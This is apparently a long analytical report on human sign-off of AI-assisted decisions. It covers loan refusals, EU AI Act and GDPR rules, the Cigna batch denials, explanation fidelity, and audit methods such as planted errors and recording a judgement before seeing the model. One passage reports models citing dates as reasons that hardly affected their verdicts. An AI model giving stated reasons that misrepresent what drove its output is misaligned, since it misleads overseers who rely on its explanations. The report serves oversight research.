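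Bainbridge described the underlying problem in 1983 as an "irony of automation". The more a machine does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when it fails. Mitchell and colleagues add that this may in turn harm the AI, because developers train models on people's responses. If a lender trained its next model on decisions that tired officers had approved, the new model could learn the errors they missed.

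The best-known field evidence is a study of colonoscopies by Budzyń and colleagues, described in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). Experienced doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of procedures before their hospitals introduced AI, and in 22.4% of the procedures they did without it afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* calls the evidence contested. The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time, and an earlier randomised trial found that this kind of AI didn't improve detection. Research on pilots is better established. Automation left their manual skills largely intact but weakened their ability to keep track of a situation, diagnose a failure and decide what to do next.

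The loss of skill matters for explanations too, because people need to know a task to verify an answer. A loan officer who no longer assesses applications unaided may stop noticing that a debt ratio is implausible for someone in a particular job. The same explanation would then be harder to check, even though its fidelity hadn't changed.

Mitchell and colleagues recommend deliberate pauses at important decisions, rotating staff before their attention fades, and regular practice without AI. A lender could, for example, have officers decide some files before they see the model's score. It could also add files with known errors to the queue and count how many the officers catch. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI's ratings of teaching videos, including some ratings that the researchers had deliberately made wrong. The experts detected 29% of two-point errors and 55% of four-point errors,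 so a lender should plant subtle errors as well as obvious ones.

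## What does a signature on an AI-assisted decision attest?

A lender may require a loan officer to sign every refusal, but the signature alone doesn't tell an applicant, an auditor or a court what the officer is vouching for. It could mean any of four things:

- **A person looked.** The officer opened the file and considered it before signing.
- **The outcome is right.** The officer judges that this applicant should not get the loan.
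- **The recorded reasons are the signer's own.** The debt ratio and the missed payment persuaded the officer, who did not just copy them from the screen.
- **The system worked as described.** The model reached its score in the way the explanation indicates.

One of these can be true without the others. In the invented loan case, an officer could read the whole file, decide that the high debt ratio justifies refusal under the lender's policy, and honestly record that reason. The officer could vouch for the review, the outcome and the reasons, but not for the system, because its explanation leaves out the postcode. An officer who signed every file without reading it would still be right on most of them if the model usually was, so a good record of outcomes doesn't show that anyone reviewed the files.

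Officers know whether they read a file and usually have some idea of what persuaded them. But they can't know whether an explanation matches how the model worked unless someone has tested it, so a developer or auditor is better placed to vouch for the explanation's accuracy.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act deals with human oversight in Article 14, which covers high-risk systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, as Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, points out. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, a provider must supply such a system in a form that enables the people overseeing it, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

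- understand what it can and can't do, and watch for anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

Article 14 requires that an overseer be able to do all these things. It doesn't require anyone to examine each case, and it doesn't mention signatures or recorded reasons. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, so if they signed, they would be vouching for the match itself. Lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

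The duty to enable correct interpretation comes closest to requiring fidelity, since a misleading explanation makes a score hard to interpret correctly. But Article 14 mentions interpretation tools only as an example of what to take into account. It sets no accuracy standard for them and doesn't require anyone to test them. A provider could add SHAP bar charts, teach officers to read them and plausibly claim to have complied.

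Article 14 doesn't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) moved the starting date from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as a loan model. For systems covered by EU product safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028. The Act will generally cover a system already in use only if its design changes significantly after the relevant date. A private lender that introduces a model in November 2027 and doesn't change its design may never have to comply.

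Article 86 gives an applicant the right to ask the deployer, here the lender, to explain a decision based on a high-risk system's output. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the applicant must believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the lender must respond with "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The Act's introductory recitals, quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86*, describe the right more narrowly, as covering decisions based "mainly" on the output.

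This wording requires the explanation to be intelligible, but it is less clear about whether the explanation must be faithful to the model's reasoning. Explaining the system's role might require only a statement that a model recommended refusal and an officer agreed. The main elements of the decision might be the officer's reasons, the model's or both. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that the explanation must let people challenge the decision effectively, which would take more than a statement that a model was involved.

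Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making*, doubts that lenders using complex models could provide this. Methods such as LIME only approximate a model's reasoning, so Douglas concludes that a right to explanation is feasible only for readable models. That goes too far for a single decision, because a lender can rerun the application without the postcode and report the new score. But Article 86 doesn't require the lender to run that test or any other.

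Article 86's starting date is also open to argument. The 2026 regulation postpones only the first three sections of Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The law firm Steptoe says in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* that obligations the amendments don't specifically address keep their original dates, which suggests that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. A lender could reply that the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are among those postponed, so its model doesn't yet count as high-risk.

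### When the score is the decision

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. A loan officer's signature may not be enough to keep a lending decision from counting as solely automated.

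The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruling in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023) makes that assumption risky. The case concerned a woman who was refused a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave the lender negative information about her. When she asked about it, SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

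The German court handling her case saw a gap in protection because SCHUFA, which hadn't made the lending decision, wouldn't have to explain it, and the lender couldn't explain how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The CJEU closed the gap by ruling that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it, in the words of the order quoted by the law firm Michalsons. The bank in her case refused a loan "in almost all cases" when the score was poor, according to another law firm, TLT.

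The ruling depends on how much weight the score carries, not on whether a person acts afterwards. It concerns an agency that sends scores to a separate lender, so it doesn't directly settle the invented case, where the lender runs its own model. But if the lender's officers signed almost every refusal the model recommended, the lender would have trouble arguing that their signatures made much difference.

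The German law in the SCHUFA case also forbids scores based exclusively on address data, and requires companies to tell people beforehand if address data will contribute to a score. The German court doubted whether this law was compatible with the GDPR. Even if it is, an applicant would learn from the notice only that their postcode might count, not whether it had changed the result.

### The procedure "actually applied"

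The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) deals with explanations that may be false. A mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy enough. Yet the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. Dun & Bradstreet said it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting".

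The court in Vienna asked whether she was entitled to enough information to check that the decision had really been based on the explanation. An expert it appointed thought she should receive her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges assigned that same value. To let her check this, the expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to list scores calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

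The CJEU held that people are entitled to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, so a formula or a full description of every step would not be enough. The court suggested that a company might comply by telling people how far different personal data would have changed the result, which is a kind of counterfactual explanation.

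The phrase "actually applied" is the clearest requirement of fidelity in any of these rules, and the explanation must also be intelligible. But the CJEU didn't adopt the expert's list or require companies to give people the means to check an explanation. If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. Someone outside the company could then compare the explanation with the real method, but only once there was a dispute.

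In the invented loan case, an honest counterfactual explanation would give the applicant good reason to ask what other factors counted, even if it covered only the two listed ones. The lender would have to say that removing both the debt ratio and the missed payment lowers the score only to 0.66, which still leads to a refusal.

This duty applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. If the officer genuinely makes the decision, the applicant may have to rely on the looser wording of Article 86. Real human review could therefore leave the applicant with a weaker right to learn what the model did.

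### Clinical software in the United States

A 2016 US statute excludes some software that advises clinicians from the definition of a medical device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), final guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets this provision. One condition for exclusion is that clinicians can independently review the basis of a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely primarily on the software.

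Makers of medical AI must meet this condition only if they want to avoid regulation as a device. The software must give a basis for its advice that a clinician can understand and assess. If a program recommends a lower dose and cites the patient's kidney results and a published guideline, the clinician can check both without knowing how the model arrived at its advice. The condition is therefore closer to Fok and Weld's idea of verifiability than to fidelity.

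Software that meets all the conditions is also exempt from the FDA's requirements for devices, including any review before sale. The clinician's ability to check the advice partly replaces outside testing, so it matters that clinicians have the time and knowledge to check it, but the condition doesn't require anyone to measure whether they have both.

The rules differ in which meanings of a signature they support:

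| Rule | A person looked | The outcome is right | The reasons are the signer's own | The system worked as described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | An overseer must be able to intervene | Two people must verify biometric matches | Not required | An overseer must be able to notice anomalies |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Not required | Not required | Unclear | The deployer must explain the system's role |
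| GDPR, as the CJEU interprets it | A person can often demand human intervention | A person can often contest it | Not required | The company must explain the procedure actually applied |
| US exclusion for clinical software | A clinician must be able to review the basis | Not required | The clinician should not have to rely primarily on the software | Not required |

None of these provisions requires signers to confirm that the recorded reasons are their own, or requires anyone to test an explanation's fidelity before a person relies on it.

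### Denials in 1.2 seconds

A signature may not show that the signer looked at the case. ProPublica's *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (Rucker, Miller and Armstrong, 2023) describes PxDx, a system that the US health insurer Cigna used to flag claims for tests and treatments it did not accept for the listed diagnosis. Doctors then signed the denials in batches. Over two months in 2022, they denied more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to internal company documents.

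Cigna called the report biased and incomplete, and denied that its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It said the system sped up payment for routine screenings by automatically approving claims with the right codes. Cigna later added that the reviews didn't deny anyone care because they took place after treatment. Patients could still face a bill, though.

PxDx matched codes and was much simpler than a modern AI model, so an accurate explanation would have been easy to give: the code on the claim wasn't on the list for that diagnosis. The problem was review time rather than fidelity, since no doctor can read a patient's record in 1.2 seconds.

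If the codes were enough to decide the claims, as Cigna's reply suggests, the doctors' signatures added nothing and Cigna could have presented the denials as automatic. If the claims needed medical judgment, the signatures implied a review that can't have taken place in most cases. Lumbroso defends quick approval on the grounds that it can follow earlier deliberation. That defence might apply to the decision to put a code on the list, but it doesn't apply to an unusual patient for whom the list was wrong.

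### Conditions for meaningful oversight

The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, has described what a signer would need. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) adopts four conditions from work by Sterz and colleagues:

- **Means to intervene.** The system lets the overseer step in and override its decisions.
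- **Information.** The overseer has what they need to understand and evaluate a decision.
- **Agency.** The overseer is really able to override the system when appropriate.
- **Fitting intentions.** The overseer is trying to reduce risks to the people affected.

The conditions are more demanding than Article 14 because they cover the overseer's working conditions as well as the system's design. An override button satisfies the requirement for a means of intervening, but it does little to help an overseer who expects trouble for pressing it. The conditions are not legally binding, and the EDPS says it isn't interpreting the law.

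From 2014 to 2019, Poland's employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers had formal authority to change the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the algorithm. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited changes because they feared scrutiny from above.

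In Australia's Robodebt scheme, intentions were the main problem. From 2016 to 2019, the government matched tax data with the incomes welfare recipients had reported, and issued debt notices where the two differed. Staff were supposed to validate the notices, but their targets rewarded volume over accuracy, and many processed them without a proper review. The EDPS also cites a study of 1,400 professionals in human resources and lending, who tended to put their company's interests first and were no more likely to follow an AI's fair recommendations than its unfair ones.

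The loan officer in the invented case doesn't meet the information condition, whatever their intentions, because the screen leaves out the postcode.

The EDPS recommends regular external audits to check whether reviews are genuine. These would examine how often overseers follow the system, whether they have enough time and whether their employer welcomes disagreement. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish tool for assessing the risk of domestic violence, found that police followed its recommendations 95% of the time. That could mean the tool is usually right or that officers rarely question it, so an auditor would also need to know how often officers rejected its wrong recommendations.

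### Can an oversight rule make matters worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that oversight rules can do harm even when organisations follow them. Green surveyed 41 policies and found that they generally relied on people to correct an algorithm's mistakes. But the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably, partly because of automation bias.

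If so, a rule that requires a human overseer leaves the algorithm's flaws in place while making it look safe. A government agency can answer objections to a biased tool by pointing to the official who makes the final decision. When something goes wrong, that official may take the blame instead of the agency that bought the tool or the company that built it. In Green's view, the rule legitimises a system that the agency perhaps shouldn't have adopted.

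Green's argument depends on how well people perform the particular task. In some of the experiments described earlier, people working with AI did better than people or AI alone, so a human check can be worth having. Green is also writing about governments, which can impose decisions on people who have no alternative. But the central worry applies equally to a private lender that hides the postcode from its officers while citing their signatures as protection against discrimination.

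Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for a particular decision, and to show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, before adopting it. The public could then review the plan and approve or reject it. The EDPS similarly warns against treating human oversight as a reason to deploy a defective system, and against making overseers scapegoats for its failures.

A lender could apply the same standard by testing, before it put the model into use, whether its officers could catch planted errors, including refusals driven by postcodes, with the explanations on their screens. If they couldn't, the lender would have no grounds for presenting their signatures as a safeguard against such errors.

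## Can a signer's justification be checked against the model's reasoning?

To find out whether a loan officer refused an applicant for the same reasons as the model, an auditor can compare three lists: the officer's justification, meaning the reasons the officer recorded; the factors in the explanation on the officer's screen; and the factors that changed the model's score when a tester removed them. In the invented loan case, the lists are:

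| List | Contents |
|---|---|
| Officer's justification | Debt ratio, missed payment |
| Explanation on the screen | Debt ratio, missed payment |
| Removal tests | Postcode, debt ratio |

The overlap between two lists measures how far they agree:

*overlap = items on both lists ÷ items on at least one list*

The justification and the explanation contain the same two items, so their overlap is 2 ÷ 2 = 1. The justification and the tests share only the debt ratio out of three distinct items, so their overlap is 1 ÷ 3, or one third. An auditor who compared the justification only with the explanation would report perfect agreement and miss the postcode.

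The measure is crude. It gives every factor the same weight, although removing the postcode lowers the score by 0.35 and removing the debt ratio lowers it by only 0.14. It is also only as accurate as the tests. If the missed payment did raise the score, through the applicant's credit rating, the true overlap between the officer and the model would be two thirds. An auditor will usually learn more by asking why an item is missing from a list than from the number.

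### What each pattern could mean

Three lists can match or differ in five ways:

| Pattern | Likely meaning | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| All three match | The explanation is accurate and the officer gave the model's reasons | Whether the officer reached them independently |
| Officer and explanation match, tests differ | The explanation is unfaithful | Whether the officer copied it or really agrees with it |
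| Officer and tests match, explanation differs | The explanation is unfaithful, but the officer and the model used the same factors | Whether those factors should count |
| Explanation and tests match, officer differs | The explanation is accurate and the officer had other grounds | Whether the officer's grounds are better or worse |
| All three differ | The explanation is unfaithful and the officer didn't follow it | Whether the officer's grounds justify the decision |

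The loan case is an example of the second pattern. The third can be more worrying than it looks, because the officer and the model may share a bad reason. For example, an officer who distrusts certain neighbourhoods might write "high-risk area", which would agree with the tests better than the explanation does. A lender that rewarded officers for matching the model would encourage this.

When only the officer's reasons differ, the mismatch may show that oversight is working. Suppose the officer phoned the applicant's employer and learned that the job ends next month. The model never had that information, so no test of the model could find it. But an officer who ignored an accurate explanation and refused the loan on a hunch would produce the same mismatch. To tell the two apart, the auditor has to check the officer's reasons against the file and the lending policy.

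### Why a match proves little

If the officer read the explanation before writing the justification, the two may match only because the officer copied it. For this kind of check, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) proves that if two cases leave the same record but differ in the respect that matters, a monitor that reads only the record can't judge both correctly. Its example is a bibliography reference, which looks the same whether or not the cited paper exists.

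The officer's screen is a record of this kind. It could show "debt ratio, missed payment" both for a model that uses postcodes and for one that doesn't. An officer who relied on the screen would write the same justification for both models, and the overlap would be 1 each time. Someone would need other evidence to tell the models apart, such as the result of running the application again without the postcode.

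An officer who never saw the screen could still list the same reasons as the model, simply because those reasons are plausible. Most people would expect a refusal letter to mention high debts and missed payments. A language model that learned from human writing would tend to mention them too, whatever drove its recommendation.

A model's explanation can include a plausible reason that has little effect on its output. In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge whether a person or an AI had supplied a document's wording, and which had supplied its ideas, and to explain their verdicts. In 9.5% of its explanations of entirely human texts, Claude Opus 5.5 cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. The researchers then changed every year to 2026 in 190 documents that contained dates. For Opus 5.5 and two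 other strong models, this changed at most four of the 190 verdicts on either question, no more than simply asking again did.

An editor who accepted Opus 5.5's argument about dates would have relied on something that hardly affected its verdicts. The dates may have had some influence in documents where the other evidence was enough by itself. But the same edit changed 30 of the weaker DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's verdicts about ideas, so the same reason can influence one model much more than another. A lender that replaces its model therefore has to repeat its tests, even if the new explanations look the same.

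### Same verdict, different reasons

Agreement on the decision is even weaker evidence of shared reasons. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) gave the same 500 short moral cases to seven language models and to people, with three people judging each case. The three strongest models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2, agreed with the majority human judgment on 88% to 89% of cases.

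For some cases, people and models also chose the principles behind their judgment from a list of ten, which included harm, justice and keeping promises. The researchers compared the choices with the same measure of overlap as in the loan case:

| Who was compared | Everyday wrongs | Excuses for not doing a duty |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| A person and a model | 0.35 | 0.24 |
| Two of the strongest models | 0.69 | 0.48 |

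People and models often reached the same verdict while citing different principles. But people differed from one another almost as much, so most of the disagreement isn't specific to AI. The strongest models agreed with each other far more than people did (last row), so a lender that asked a second model to confirm the first one's reasons might get agreement too easily.

The figures also help in judging how low an overlap score is. An overlap of one third between an officer and a model would look alarming if two officers normally scored 0.9, but not if they normally scored 0.4. A lender could measure the normal overlap by giving the same files to several officers separately. Machidon and colleagues add that the reasons people and models state aren't proof of what caused their judgments, so the study only compares stated reasons with each other. It has no equivalent of the removal tests.

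### Should the signer and the model share reasons?

One view is that the signer answers for the outcome and can justify it on independent grounds. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) defends a version of this view using the philosophical distinction between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. In the paper's example, a man donates blood because the blood service will test it for a disease he fears he has. His motive explains the donation but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone at risk.

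Babic and colleagues argue that methods such as LIME and SHAP are supposed to reveal a model's motivating reasons but don't, and that people affected by a decision mainly need normative ones. They compare the person reviewing an AI's decision to an appeals judge, who asks whether the reasons in the trial judge's opinion are sound, not whether the trial judge, a former prosecutor, was really moved by sympathy for the police.

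But Babic and colleagues accept that evidence of a bribe would be relevant to an appeal, however good the written opinion. A forbidden factor in a loan model seems closer to a bribe than to a judge's temperament, because it would taint the decision even if the outcome were defensible.

Another of their examples also supports the opposite view. To show that understanding a system doesn't always create trust, they imagine a system for allocating organs that is transparent and fair, except that it penalises patients who drive red sports cars. But people rightly lose trust in this system because they can see the rule about cars. If the system were opaque, they might go on trusting it.

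On the opposing view, the signer also answers for the process. Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022), in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, start from the principle that people are directly responsible for an act only if they are in a position to know what they are doing. In their example, Herbert, a personnel manager, follows an accredited system's advice and rejects April, a Black applicant. He has no way of knowing that the system is biased against Black women. He is responsible for rejecting April but not for discriminating against her, and perhaps nobody else is responsible for that either.

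If Herbert could see that the system had relied on April's university, hobbies and zip code, he might recognise that the university is a historically Black college and that the zip code covers a mainly Black neighbourhood. He could then check how the system rated similar candidates. Like Herbert without this information, the officer in the loan case can answer for refusing the applicant but not for using the postcode to do it.

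Baum and colleagues also consider what happens when the person and the system disagree. Herbert has read the applications himself and puts April in his top three, but the system doesn't. Its ranking may reflect bias, or it may reflect a pattern of people with her qualifications soon leaving for better jobs. Without the system's reasons, Herbert can't tell which, so choosing either his ranking or the system's would be arbitrary. Baum and colleagues concede that he could sometimes rely on whichever had the better record, his own judgment or the system, but such records are often hard to establish. A lender, for example, never finds out whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

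Neither side requires the signer's reasons to match the model's. Baum and colleagues want Herbert to see the system's reasons so that he can weigh them against his own, and he might reject them. The two sides disagree about whether a signer needs to know what drove the model.

Work on meaningful human control offers a third approach. The idea comes from debates about autonomous weapons, where critics worried that a person might be formally in charge but do no more than press a button when a light came on. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose two conditions:

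- **Tracking.** The system can respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of the situation.
- **Tracing.** It is always possible to trace an outcome back to at least one person involved in designing or operating the system.

The tracking condition depends on how the model behaves. If the lender thinks debts should count and postcodes shouldn't, the score should change with the applicant's debts and stay the same when only the postcode changes. The model in the loan case fails on the postcode, and the officer's justification can't change that. The tracing condition might lead to whoever chose the model's inputs, since they had more control than the officer over whether the model used the postcode.

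The signer may not need an explanation from the model to know enough. *Executive Judgement in AI-Mediated Decision-Making Environments* (Hill, 2026) describes a gap between the grounds a decision needs and those the person authorising it can see, understand and challenge. The gap can be small even with an opaque system if the signer receives good evidence about its limits, but an explainable system can still leave a large gap if someone drops an important doubt or assumption from the briefing. Hill's account is theoretical and presents no data, but it fits the loan case well. The officer would learn more from the single line "score without postcode: 0.45" than from a longer explanation that left it out.

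Which view is right about a particular refusal depends mostly on whether the officer would have refused without seeing the score. If so, the officer can defend the outcome on independent grounds, although the lender still has a faulty model to fix. If the 0.80 score changed the decision, a justification that mentions only debts and a missed payment is incomplete. But officers may not know whether the score changed their decision.

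### Do signers know their own reasons?

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't report accurately on what influenced their judgments. In their best-known study, presented as a consumer survey, 52 passers-by chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings and explained their choice. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

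In another experiment, 81 students memorised pairs of words, including the pair "ocean" and "moon", and later had to name a detergent. Learning related pairs like this raised the share of target answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students could remember nearly all the pairs but almost never gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known brand, or that their mother used it.

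Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by working out what would plausibly have caused them. If so, their explanations will be right when the real cause is obvious and plausible, and wrong otherwise. A loan officer would then report fairly well how a high debt ratio influenced a decision, but not how a neighbourhood's reputation or a number on the screen did.

The studies have weaknesses, several of which Nisbett and Wilson point out themselves. They chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking foolish. Position may also have been only one of several causes, so some people may have been right to say that something else mattered more. The studies also don't rule out that people could report such influences accurately, for instance with training. Critics who reanalysed data from a related experiment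 by Nisbett and Bellows found evidence that people had some access to their own mental processes.

*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) makes the more basic objection that researchers have confused introspection of a decision process with knowledge of what caused the decision. A shopper might accurately describe comparing the stockings without knowing why the last pair seemed best. This is a fair defence of introspection, but it doesn't help an auditor much, because when an officer writes "refused because of the debt ratio", the auditor wants to know what caused the refusal.

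*Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individual people giving reasons that couldn't be true. The researchers showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the photograph the person had not chosen, then asked why they had chosen it.

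Participants noticed only 46 of 354 swaps at once, or 13%. Counting those who said afterwards that they had noticed something, the figure was no more than 26%. Participants noticed somewhat more swaps when they had unlimited time, but not when the faces were less similar. The researchers call this failure to notice a swap "choice blindness". Raters who didn't know which photographs had been swapped found the reasons for swapped faces just as detailed, emotional and confident as the reasons for real choices. Some participants cited a feature that only the swapped face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde woman.

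People may have noticed the swap but been afraid to say so. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the experiment had ruled this out, but someone too embarrassed to speak during a test might still be embarrassed afterwards. McLaughlin and Somerville extended the method to pensions and investments in *Choice blindness in financial decision making* (2013), and report that many people still miss such swaps when researchers account for attention, engagement and social pressure. In *Magic at the Marketplace* (2010), an experiment with jam and tea, Hall and colleagues found that shoppers detected no more than a third of the swaps overall, and no more than half even between cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit jam.

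A second objection is that not all the reasons were invented. Some people, while looking at the photo of the solemn woman, said they had chosen her because she smiled, so their original choice still shaped what they said. Many other answers were too general to classify. And people who gave a false reason for a choice they didn't make may still have had a good reason for the one they did.

The experiments show that a confident, detailed justification can be false without its author knowing. They don't show that a loan officer's justification is probably false, because officers are in a better position than these volunteers: they can consult a written policy and a file. Still, an auditor shouldn't assume the officer's list is true when comparing the model's with it.

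Lenders can test officers for hidden influences much as they test models. An officer can't review the same file twice with a fresh mind, but the lender can give half its officers a file with one postcode and the other half the same file with a different postcode. If refusals differ by more than chance would explain, postcodes are influencing the officers, whatever reasons they give. Without records or tests, such influences may be visible only across many decisions. Lumbroso describes felony sentencing in Virginia, where judges used their discretion in racially patterned ways among defendants with identical risk scores. The judges didn't have to record their reasons in a form that others could assess, and only a later statistical study revealed the pattern.

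### Recording a judgement before the model's

The simplest way to find out whether the officer's reasons came from the screen is to have the officer write them down before seeing it. Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, propose a procedure for accountants that works as follows:

1. The accountant records an independent estimate.
2. The accountant sees the AI's output, with links to its sources.
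3. The accountant checks the evidence and the reasoning.
4. The accountant signs a conclusion that explains which advice they accepted and which they rejected.

Suppose the loan officer's first note gives only the debt ratio as grounds for refusal, and the officer adds the missed payment after seeing the screen. The overlap between the officer's reasons and the explanation rises from 1/2 to 1, while their overlap with the test results falls from 1/2 to 1/3. The explanation has therefore moved the officer's reasons away from the factors that the tests found, a shift that would not be visible if the officer had written only one justification at the end.

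The first note also helps show whether the score changed the decision, and it is much better evidence than the officer's memory. If the officer first wanted to approve the loan but refused it after seeing 0.80, the model influenced the decision.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), which discusses AI systems that build and test software, gives a further reason for judging first: people who read the machine's verdict before forming a view become more likely to make the same mistakes as the machine, so they are no longer an independent check on it.

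Huang and colleagues tested technical features of their proposal but not whether it improves accountants' judgments. They warn that people may stick to a mistaken first estimate, and that compulsory checks can become a formality. Experimenters have used the basic method. Cohen and colleagues, for example, had students answer puzzles alone before they saw the AI's answer. A lender could do the same with a random sample of files, which would take less time than doing it with all of them.

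### Asking what would have changed the decision

Lumbroso proposes that every important choice come with a statement of what would have changed it, in a form someone else can test. This gives a reviewer something to test that a justification without such a condition does not, and a made-up condition can fail the test. Lumbroso distinguishes three levels. A reason is legible if a reviewer can read it, contestable if it also says what would overturn it, and verifiable if the reviewer can check it against what the decision-maker actually does.

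In the loan case, the officer might write, "I would have approved this loan if the debt ratio had been normal and there had been no missed payment." If the lender runs the model with both changes, the score is 0.66, so the model would still recommend refusal. The officer and the model agreed on the real application but would have disagreed on the changed one. The auditor can therefore tell that their reasons differed without having to decide whether two differently worded reasons mean the same thing.

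This test shows whether the model's decision depends on the condition the officer stated, but not whether the officer's own decision does. To check that, the lender would have to give the officer a similar file later, with a normal debt ratio and no missed payment, and see whether the officer approved it. VERDICT's pivotal flip rate comes from the corresponding test on AI systems.

Lumbroso supports the proposal with examples, mostly from personal projects, and presents them as illustrations rather than controlled evidence. One risk is that officers would learn a few safe phrases, such as "I would have approved with a lower debt ratio." That is true of almost any refusal, so the lender should ask for a figure it can test.

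### Planting known errors

A lender can also plant errors in the officers' files, as the *EduPanel* researchers did in an AI's ratings. But an officer may be good at finding planted errors and still miss the model's own. Ghanem suggests comparing the two rates:

*ratio = share of the system's own errors that the reviewer misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that the reviewer misses*

A ratio of 1 suggests that reviewers' mistakes are independent of the model's, and a higher ratio suggests that the two tend to occur in the same places. For example, if reviewers missed 12 of 20 errors that the model had made and 6 of 20 planted ones, the ratio would be 0.60 ÷ 0.30 = 2. The reviewers might share the model's assumptions, or its explanations might be leading them to overlook its mistakes.

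The comparison is fair only if the two sets of errors are equally hard to spot. It also requires real errors by the model, which are hard to identify when nobody knows whether a refused applicant would have repaid. A lender could use errors it can establish in other ways, such as wrongly recorded payments or refusals that reverse when only the postcode changes.

Planted errors can also reveal copying. The lender could take a closed file and add a factor to the explanation that appears nowhere in the application, such as a recent request for credit. An officer who included that factor in the justification would have copied it from the screen without checking it against the application.

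Researchers have tried a version of each check, but the fuller procedures are still proposals:

| Check | Tried | Proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before disclosure | Cohen and colleagues measured how students' answers changed at each stage | Huang and colleagues would make it part of every signed accounting judgment |
| Testing a stated reason | Desai and colleagues changed the dates that models had cited | Lumbroso would require a testable condition for every important choice |
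| Planted errors | *EduPanel* counted the errors that experts caught | Ghanem would compare them with the system's own errors |

### Comparing human reasons with a model's internals

Tutek and colleagues came close to testing human reasons against a model's internals when they compared people's ratings of reasoning steps with the effects of unlearning those steps. But those people were rating text the model had written, not deciding a case themselves or signing for the result.

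A direct test would start with the reasons officers recorded before and after seeing the explanation. Researchers would then change each factor the officers cited and measure the effect on the model's recommendation. If the model takes the debt ratio and the postcode as separate inputs, researchers can change either one and rerun it. They would need to change the model's activations only for something it infers, such as a neighbourhood it works out from the name of a bank branch. An officer might well pick up the same clue from the file without noticing, so researchers would have to vary the branch name in the officers' files too.

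## Does a model's stated uncertainty show when it is likely to be wrong?

A faithful explanation can accompany a wrong answer, so an overseer also needs an indication of how likely the model is to be wrong. Most systems can state their confidence, as a percentage or in a phrase such as "I am fairly sure". This stated confidence helps predict errors, but it is usually too high, and it is least reliable on unusual cases, where an overseer needs it most.

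### Two kinds of uncertainty

A model can be uncertain because the case is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks relevant knowledge (epistemic uncertainty). LaRocco, Tan and colleagues (2026) apply this distinction to prescribing in *The Clinician's Veto*. If good evidence supports several treatments and no research clearly favours one, the uncertainty is aleatoric, and more training data wouldn't remove it. If the patient is unlike almost anyone in the training data, the uncertainty is epistemic, and data on similar patients would reduce it.

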